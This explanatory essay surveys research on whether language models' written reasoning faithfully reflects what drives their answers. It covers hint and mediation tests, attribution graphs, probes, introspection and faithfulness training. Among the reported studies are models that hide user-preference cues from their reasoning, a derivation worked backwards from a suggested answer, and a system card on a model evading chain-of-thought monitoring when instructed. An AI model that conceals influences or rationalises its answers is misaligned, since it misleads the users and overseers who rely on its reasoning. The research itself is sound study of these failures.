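Models increasingly work as agents that look things up with tools, such as a program that fetches a user's emails, and what a tool returns can also influence their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 downloadable models, including the recent DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a cue might reveal that the user is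 liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

The researchers counted how often the reasoning behind answers that took the user's preferred side stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they read it in a summary. They also stated it less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce how often they stated it.

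However, many of the answers that matched the user's preference may have done so by coincidence. Each preference had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers that took a stance matched the user's side. A model that ignored the cues would match about half the time. If cues from tools had less influence on the answers, the models would also have had less to disclose. The study shows that reasoning is less informative about cues from tools, but it doesn't show how often reasoning conceals an influence.

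*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how training can lead a model to rely on influences it doesn't report. The researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints and rewarded correct answers. Because 75% of the hints were correct, the model could score about 75% by copying them. As training went on, it followed wrong hints much more often but seldom mentioned any hint. Four changes to the training method each made it mention hints substantially more often.

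Companies can examine the full text of their newest models' reasoning but often show outsiders only a summary, so outsiders can't apply the hint test to the original text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often Astra leaves out an influence without being told to.

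### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, responded to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text has to leave out most of the many calculations a model does in parallel. They also found that other tests, which alter the reasoning or make the model forget a step, often count reasoning as faithful even though it does not mention the hint.

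Part of this disagreement is about words. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, so they count omitting a critical cause as unfaithful by definition. But omitting a cause is still different from stating a false one. Suppose Ruth says that she rejected an applicant because of his inexperience. Her explanation is true but incomplete if his accent also influenced her, and false if only his accent did. The hint test cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the hint made a difference and that the text didn't mention it.

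Zaman and Srivastava used repeated sampling to test whether models omit hints from their stated reasoning only because they compress it. If so, they reasoned, some replies should mention a hint that others leave out. They had models answer each hinted question 128 times, kept the replies that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of several replies would mention the hint. For the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies reached about 90% in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% in the other two small models. For two other kinds of hint, which gave the answer in data attached to the question or marked it with black squares, extra replies made little difference in any of the three models.

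The 90% figure sounds more impressive than it is. If each reply independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user who reads one reply would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The rise in the chance of at least one mention as replies accumulate is uninformative, because that chance can never fall. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were just occasional luck, the chance should grow similarly for every kind of hint. But if the models almost never mention some kinds, we would expect the chance to stay nearly flat for those kinds.

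Their classifier was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the comparison with other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusion, but they did not check the 90% figure this way. The sampling experiment shows that some models can mention a hint they usually omit, but it does not show that their usual reasoning is faithful.

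### How an unmentioned hint can act through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava have a stronger argument that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits a hint. The hint can change the written reasoning, which can then change the answer. *Causal mediation analysis* separates this indirect effect from the hint's other effects.

Suppose a user asks a model to diagnose a patient whose test results point to anaemia, but adds that the cause is surely the thyroid. The model writes one piece of reasoning when the question includes this remark and another when it does not, and neither mentions the remark. Since the model computes its answer from the question and the reasoning, researchers can pair each version of the question with each piece of reasoning and measure the probability that the model answers "thyroid".

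| Question | Reasoning the model wrote | Probability of "thyroid" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the remark | Without the remark | 0.10 |
| With the remark | Without the remark | 0.30 |
| Without the remark | With the remark | 0.50 |
| With the remark | With the remark | 0.80 |

The *direct effect* is the change from adding the remark while keeping the original reasoning:

0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

The *indirect effect* is the change from substituting the reasoning that the remark produced, while leaving the remark itself out of the question:

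0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

In this invented example, the remark has more influence through the reasoning than directly. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is 0.10 more than the sum of those two effects, because the remark and the changed reasoning reinforce each other.

In the real experiment, Zaman and Srivastava averaged such differences over many questions. For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when data attached to the question gave the answer, and smaller when black squares marked it. In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the attached data was negative, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

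This is good evidence that such reasoning is often among the causes of the answer, but reasoning can help cause an answer without being faithful. In the example, the remark might lead the model to play down the signs of anaemia and dwell on the patient's tiredness. The resulting argument helps produce the answer, so it is an operative ground as well as a stated reason. But the reader does not learn that the remark slanted the argument, and so may give the argument too much weight.

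### Two answers traced inside a model

Researchers using the hint test or mediation analysis infer a model's grounds from changes in its answers. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal calculation directly, using *attribution graphs*, which map how features inside a model contribute to its output. Barez and colleagues describe two of the cases that Lindsey's team traced.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the internal process worked like a table of remembered sums and included a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Other features calculated the sum. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

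Barez and colleagues classify this as an omission, because the model did not mention the remembered sums. If the model never carried a one, though, its explanation is also partly false. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people make a similar error when they explain their responses by citing a plausible cause. A model drawing on how people usually explain addition would describe carrying the one. The mistake in the explanation does not cast doubt on the sum, since the model, like Wiley, may have used a good method and then misdescribed it.

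In the second case, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that gave the value of a cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to get 0.8. The derivation therefore presented 0.8 as a premise for the answer, when the suggested answer was the model's ground for 0.8.

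This is much closer to rationalisation. The steps fit the conclusion because the model produced them to fit it, so the fit is no evidence that the conclusion is true. The hint test could have shown that the suggestion affected the answer, but not that the model had worked backwards from it to the steps. Two traced cases do not show how often either kind of misreport happens, and Barez and colleagues note that methods this detailed often scale poorly.

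### Whether models can report their own internal states

A model might omit an influence on its answer because it has no information about that influence, or because the information does not appear in the text. Recent experiments bear on this by testing whether models have *privileged access* to themselves, meaning information that an observer with the same record of their behaviour would lack.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and their results suggest the model had information that its behaviour alone would not reveal. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that people report how they weigh a home's features better than observers can estimate it. Song and colleagues, however, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the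 replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

A more direct test is to plant a state inside the model and ask about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for this called *concept injection*. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, add it to the model's activity during another task, and ask whether the model detects anything unusual. In some trials, the model detected and identified the concept. It described the one for capital letters as "overly intense" and "high-volume". Because the researchers know what they injected, they can check whether the report is correct, which is rarely possible with people. But the models detected injected concepts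 only in some circumstances, and they don't encounter such injections in ordinary use.

There is also evidence that models can report how strongly they favour an answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed models examples of their own scores and found that the models could often predict how strongly they represented one candidate answer compared with another. When the researchers amplified a representation, the predictions changed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities models state with the decisions they make in tasks such as screening for kidney disease. The stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the beliefs that best explained those decisions, especially in the most capable models.

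People can know which answer they favour without knowing why, as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment illustrates. Similarly, a model might accurately report that it is 80% confident that the patient has thyroid disease but fail to report that the user's remark caused that confidence.

How researchers ask also affects what a model reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the injection experiment with a downloadable model that has 32 billion parameters. When the researchers simply asked whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% if they had and 0.2% if they had not. Better prompts made the difference much larger, so the model had information about the injection that its answer to the simple question barely revealed. A model's denial that something influenced it is therefore weak evidence that nothing did.

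## Whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning

An answer can depend on a chain of thought that omits an important influence, and a chain of thought can give good, complete reasons without affecting the answer. The hint test checks for influences that the text omits. Other experiments test whether the model would have given the same answer if the text had been different or absent. If the answer would have been the same, the written reasons may be like the blood results that the doctor cited for a diagnosis she had already reached on a hunch.

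### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Many of these experiments build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning on each question. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to work out what percentage of the population have at least four. It multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and answered 7.2%.

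In the *truncation* test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer as it would with the full reasoning, it did not need the remaining sentences to reach it. In the *error insertion* test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. When they changed 24% to 20% in the television problem, the altered figure led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and then choose 4.67%.

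The table gives results for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the change to the reasoning never altered the answer, and a score of 1 means it always did.

| Questions | Truncation score | Error insertion score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
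| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science, where it could nearly always answer without writing out any reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Truncation shows what the model could do without the rest of the text, which may differ from what it did with the full text. A model that can multiply 0.30 by 0.24 internally might still copy the product from its written working. McCain's account of basing allows for backup causes of this kind, but the truncation test does not. Error insertion can detect such cases, because a model that copies from the text will copy the mistake. On all eight sets, inserting errors changed more answers than truncation did, as we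 would expect if the model sometimes used text it didn't need. Part of the difference may be chance, since the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each inserted error.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous in the error insertion test, because the model may have ignored the text or may have read the mistake and corrected it. The design in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and deletes everything after it, so that no later step can correct the error.

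Lanham's team also tested whether reasoning might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, but accuracy did not rise. The wording might also have carried a hidden code, so they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. Where reasoning helped this model, then, it seems to have helped because of its ordinary meaning.

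Zaman and Srivastava used a version of the dots test on reasoning that had failed the hint test. They replaced all of the reasoning with a single "..." and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. If the answer changes, the model was relying on its reasoning even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and try to predict the model's answer from its internal activity, using a small trained program called a *probe*. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, at each point in the reasoning, which of four options the model would finally choose. They compared the probes with the answers the model gave when made to answer early, as in the truncation test. They also compared them with a monitor, another language model that read the text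 so far and named the answer reached, if any.

They studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly need recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved together. They also measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the monitor's. The difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. The text GPT-OSS wrote therefore indicated its progress less accurately, even on hard questions.

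Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident of its answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe assigned the model's final choice a probability above 90% throughout.

The gap between probe and monitor shows that the text did not reveal the model's confidence, but not that the text made no difference to the answer. Some of the text does seem to track real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses to the exam questions, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. In those responses, about 2.0% of steps expressed a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such expressions are therefore a sign of doubt, but an unreliable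 one. They tended to come before shifts in the probe's prediction in some settings and after them in others.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate calculations into probabilities for the next token. At each step they checked whether the correct answer had an internal probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated it. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, at which the internal probability barely changed.

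The 61.9% figure is easy to misread because it counts a step as a mismatch if the step is still working towards the answer after the internal probability passes 0.3, even though good reasoning should make an answer probable before stating it. The results were stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but that does not solve this problem. The team's intervention is more informative. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only the "confabulated" description changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more, so many of the "confabulated" steps were probably dispensable.

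### Why an early answer does not make later steps idle

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which a model's answer settles. They took reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and forced the model to answer after every sentence. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had substantially changed the model's confidence.

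Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the *commitment boundary*. In Gemma it came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After it, the reasoning often still included hedging and rechecking, but the answer the model would have given stayed the same. The researchers call these later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning they accompany the answer without helping to produce it.

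To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a hard mathematics competition, adding or subtracting up to 5. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer 27% of the time for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

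This comparison is slightly uneven because a model with altered numbers after the boundary still had the intact reasoning before it, while a model with altered numbers before the boundary had no later text that might have corrected them. Even after the boundary, altering half the numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model did not need the text after the boundary to reach its answer, but altering that text could still change the answer.

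We should expect this if some of the later steps are checks. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and its first answer is right in 95 of them. It then checks every answer and corrects four of the five mistakes. In 96 cases, deleting the check would not change the answer. Yet the checks raise accuracy from 95% to 99%, and even where a check changes nothing, the model may have kept its answer only because the answer passed.

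The way researchers locate the boundary tends to hide this. If a check fails and the model changes its answer, the answer settles later, so the failed check falls before the boundary. The checks after the boundary are mostly ones that the answer passed, and they appear to have no effect.

In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, a late reasoning step changes the answer. DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. After the model had gone through the options, the probe assigned about 90% probability to an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the text turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to a different answer. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

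Suppose two doctors each order a second test to confirm a diagnosis. One would give up the diagnosis if the result were normal, while the other would keep it whatever the result. If the test comes back as expected, neither changes her mind, so that result can't distinguish them. To distinguish the two cases in a model, researchers would have to make a check fail, for example by inserting a line that reports a contradiction, and see whether the answer changes. Altering the numbers comes closest to this. Replacing a successful check with other text doesn't show what the model would have done if the check had failed.

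Stopping models early gives a rough idea of how much the later text contributes. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95% confident, which cut the text by 68% on the exam questions and preserved 97% of the accuracy. With a similar method, Scalena and colleagues cut the text by 26% on competition mathematics and kept 98% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, however, they cut only 6% of the text, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Much of the later text can thus be cut on some tasks with little loss of accuracy, though a probe that stops the model too soon can reduce accuracy considerably. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

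An early answer can also influence the reasoning that follows. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer before writing anything. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, when the model had a strong initial preference, its reasoning tended to be shorter, support one answer and include less about why the others were wrong. The model was also more likely to give the answer it had initially favoured. Writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems. If a model has a strong initial preference, its reasoning may help to produce the answer without independently testing it.

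### Finding the steps that matter

Cutting a text at one point does not isolate the contribution of a single step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by *resampling*. They had a model continue many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

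The study used small Qwen3 models and 180 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each problem and 50 continuations from each point. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, but this step made no difference. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and it found a wrong sign. This second step raised the probability of its final answer from about 0.52 to 0.94, so its importance was 0.42.

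A step can score low even when the answer depends on it, because resampling measures how much difference it made that the model wrote this step instead of something else it might have written. Suppose a model adding two long numbers always writes down the digit it carries, and would get the sum wrong if it couldn't. Since the model was certain to write the digit, the probability of its final answer is the same just before the digit as just after it, and the step scores zero.

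The study also found that letting the smallest model reason at length raised the share of responses already likely to be correct at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the first step's score again depends on the model going on to write the rest of its reasoning, so a high score may only mean that the model reliably solves such problems by writing.

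### Whether a reader can tell

Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model specially trained for the task came close to that limit on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but not on those that ended in a right one. A reader who sees a correct answer with plausible reasoning will therefore have trouble telling which parts of the reasoning mattered.

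This affects how we should interpret studies that rely on readers' judgments. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four language models. They attributed 41.66% of the unfaithful cases to *post-hoc reasoning*, in which the steps justify an answer that was already fixed, and 57.71% to *spurious reasoning chains*, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was skipping a necessary step. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with reasoning that the experts judged unfaithful.

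A post-hoc argument may be flawless and still have no effect on the model's answer, whereas a spurious chain is visibly flawed, so the model must have reached its answer in some way that the text does not show. The experts could not see what produced any answer, so they could label only signs of unfaithfulness. Language models that read the text generally matched the experts' labels better than tests that truncated the reasoning or inserted errors into it, but this may only be because the models and the experts respond to the same signs.

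Iván Arcuschin and colleagues described a further sign in 2025. Models sometimes make an error in their written reasoning and then correct it without saying so. For example, a model might write that 3 × 7 = 27 and use 21 in the next line. Its answer then rests on 21, which no written step supports, while 27 is a stated reason but not an operative ground. Such a gap is easy to spot when the mistake is obvious, and it does not imply that the surrounding steps have no effect on the answer.

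### Comparing what the text supports with what the model uses

A model may rely on its written reasoning but not in the way the text suggests. The conclusion might follow from steps 2 and 3, for instance, while the model's prediction depends mostly on step 5. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a way to measure this. A capable language model first maps which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. The researchers then calculate two quantities for the model under study:

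- *S* is how much its prediction of a step changes when it sees the supporting steps as well as the question.
- *E* is how much the prediction changes again when it sees all the earlier text.

Adding these up over the whole response gives

unfaithfulness = *E* / (*S* + *E*).

If the supporting steps account for 8 units of change and everything else for 2, the unfaithfulness is 0.2. The second dimension is *inefficiency*, the share of all this dependence that falls on steps that do not lead to the answer. A model can therefore follow its own reasoning faithfully and still be inefficient.

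To test the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B extra information and told it not to mention this. When they told it that an expert endorsed its original answer, the unfaithfulness score for its final step on mathematics problems rose from 0.031 to 0.050, while the score for the whole response did not rise. When they gave it an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole response rose from 0.177 to 0.189. The scores rose where they should have, but only slightly.

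Some of what it counts as unfaithful may be harmless, because a step can depend on earlier text for its notation or phrasing without relying on any undisclosed reason. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. The measure of inefficiency has clearer support, since deleting the steps that led nowhere changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and task.

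### When a task is too hard to do without writing

A language model can do only a limited number of calculation steps, one after another, for each token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its answer should depend on the written text.

Lanham and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty using addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. Models changed their answers after reasoning more often when there were more numbers to add, and larger models changed theirs less often than smaller ones. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern. Responses to problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, nearly always contained at least one step that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Responses to easier school problems contained such a step less often. The contrast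 between recall and graduate-level science in DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this pattern.

Du and colleagues summarise two 2025 reports, one by Scott Emmons and colleagues and one from the evaluation group METR, as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. A model that has to work something out in writing is therefore less able to hide it from a reader, which is the point of Emmons's title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. However, this argument covers only what the model cannot do internally. A model needs no long calculation to follow a user's remark that the cause is surely the thyroid, so the remark can influence even a hard diagnosis without appearing in the written reasoning.

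Some results seem to conflict with this. Li and colleagues found that their alignment score tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). That result depends heavily on one set of planning problems, and the score measures timing rather than whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Useful early steps could lower the score by making the answer available inside the model well before the text states it.

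Experts in Shen and colleagues' study judged 38% of the reasoning on hard logic questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. Rates were also higher on questions that tested factual knowledge. Writing out the reasoning helps when a question is hard because it needs many steps that the model can do one at a time. It cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and in those cases the text may skip steps or contradict itself.

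How hard a task is also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict the final answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. A new model may not need reasoning that its predecessor needed, so researchers would have to repeat these tests for each new model. Outsiders cannot run the probes on models whose internal activity the developers keep private.

### Training models to write more faithful reasoning

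In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let a reader predict the models' behaviour. In the main version, a model answers a question with a cue added, such as the user's opinion. A second language model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction is right. Training then makes the versions that led to correct predictions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

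On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader at first detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer. After the model was trained, the reader detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise score well by reporting every cue it saw as an influence on its answer. The improvement also extended to kinds of cue that were not used in training.

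Training helped less with other influences. When the reader had to predict answers to related questions that involved no cue, training improved its accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 100 that balances detections against false alarms, training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one.

This method teaches a model to report its grounds, but not to improve them. In one test, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. After training, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that eating it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no. A reader could now see that the model's moral argument did not produce its answer.

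Making answers depend on the steps that support them has been harder. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on its own correct solutions. Its unfaithfulness score on mathematics problems, initially 0.173, rose to 0.198 with ordinary training, to 0.197 with a version designed to strengthen the model's reliance on supporting steps, and to 0.183 with one that also removed steps leading nowhere. On a harder set of problems, this last version lowered the score from 0.221 to 0.209.

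## When a model's stated reasons justify its answer

A reader can learn from a faithful chain of thought what produced an answer, but she may only want to know whether the answer is correct. Similarly, the doctor's colleague can accept the diagnosis because of the blood results, and be justified even if the doctor is not. So whether a model's reasons justify the reader in accepting its answer is a separate question from whether the answer is justified for the model.

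A reader's justification for accepting a model's answer depends on what she can check and what she knows about the model, while any justification the model has depends on the grounds it actually based the answer on. The model can have a justification only if it has something like beliefs.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and his "other close friend fable" for working on it. Fable is one of Anthropic's AI models.

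The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* shows whether it can be undone near a given point, which is possible wherever the determinant is not zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the whole map. The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

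- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it turns both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it. A reader can confirm this by hand. For the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first output is

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The other two outputs are 0. The determinant takes more algebra, but the mathematician Terence Tao called the whole check "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

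A reader who does this check is justified in believing that the conjecture is false for three variables. Foundationalists can say that her belief rests on steps she can see to be correct, and coherentists can say that it fits everything else she accepts about arithmetic. She also bases her belief on the check, so she meets any basing requirement. How Fable found the map doesn't affect her justification. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, object that the AI gave no explanation, and propose their own explanation of why certain terms appear in the formula. An explanation would help mathematicians understand the result, but they can be justified in accepting it without one.

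Most people will not do the algebra. They can rely on the mathematicians who did, or on a computer-checked proof. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map with the proof checker Isabelle. Their justification then comes from what they know about mathematicians and proof checkers, since the formula alone would give them little.

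### A derivation fitted to an answer

In the trigonometry example, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the value of a cosine. If a derivation's premises are true and every step is valid, its conclusion is true, however the model produced it. A derivation fitted to a wrong answer must therefore contain a false premise or an invalid step, and a reader who checks every premise and step can find it.

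A reader who checks only part of a derivation may overestimate her chance of finding a mistake. Suppose one of five steps is wrong and she checks the four easiest. If the mistake were equally likely to be in any step, she would have an 80% chance of finding it. But a model that works backwards from an answer may put the mistake in the step that is hardest to check. Anyone can confirm that 5 × 0.8 = 4, but few people can work out a cosine in their heads. If the mistake is always in the hardest step, she learns nothing about whether the answer is right by checking the other four.

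A user may suggest an answer to a model and get back a derivation that supports it. If she checks nothing, the derivation gives her no further reason to accept the answer, at least if the model would have produced an equally good derivation for any answer she suggested.

Using another language model as the reader may not help. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models school mathematics problems along with wrong reasoning that ended in the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 24% with no help, 54% with the wrong reasoning and 97% with sound reasoning. GPT-3.5's was 8%, 84% and 95%. GPT-3.5 therefore accepted most of the answers despite the bad arguments for them. GPT-4o did so less often and reported less confidence when the reasoning was wrong.

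Fitting a derivation to a known answer is not always a fault. In July 2026, a forum user wrote that nobody had published Fable's chain of thought for the Jacobian counterexample, and tried to reconstruct a route to it (SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*). The user gave one copy of Fable the counterexample and asked for a description of how to reach it that didn't reveal it. A second copy then tried to follow the description. The user added hints when the task was too hard and removed details when it was too easy. If the second copy succeeds, the description contains a usable route to the counterexample, though the hints may have supplied part of the answer. That route may differ from the one Fable originally took.

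Tao also worked from the known result. His explanation starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic in three ways. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic therefore usually sends three different inputs to the same output. He then restricts this multiplication to a three-dimensional space and changes the coordinates, which gives essentially the original map. This derivation supports the result because some step would have failed if the result had been false. The backward derivation of 4 would have worked equally well for any suggested answer, because the model could always have divided that answer by 5.

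### A reliable answer with a wrong account of the method

Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on remembered sums to add 36 and 59 correctly, but said that it had carried the one. A reader who wants to know whether to trust the sum can adapt BonJour's argument about the red book:

1. The model gave this answer to a question of a certain kind, such as the sum of two two-digit numbers.
2. Certain conditions hold. For example, the prompt does not suggest an answer.
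3. The model's answers to questions of that kind are very likely to be correct in those conditions.
4. This answer is therefore very likely to be correct.

The reader can support the third premise with tests. If the model got at least 1% of such sums wrong, its chance of answering 300 randomly chosen ones correctly would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 sums is therefore good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. The second premise matters because suggestions can change a model's answers, so tests without suggestions are weak evidence of how it answers prompts that contain them.

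The reader also has to judge the model's reliability on the right kind of question. Suppose a model gets 99% of two-digit sums right but only 60% of ten-digit sums. If she tests equal numbers of both and averages the results, she will expect it to be right 79.5% of the time, which is too low for short sums and too high for long ones. BonJour's observer had a similar problem with the Lotus, because someone who can reliably recognize a car by sight may not reliably recognize its make.

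None of the four steps is about how the model adds. A reader with the test results can therefore be justified in accepting the sum even if the model's account of its method is false. But a reader who accepts it because she thinks the model carried the one is relying on a false premise. The false account might also make her trust the model too widely. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so she might expect the model to be just as good at ten-digit sums. She would have no reason to expect this if she thought the model used a table of remembered short sums.

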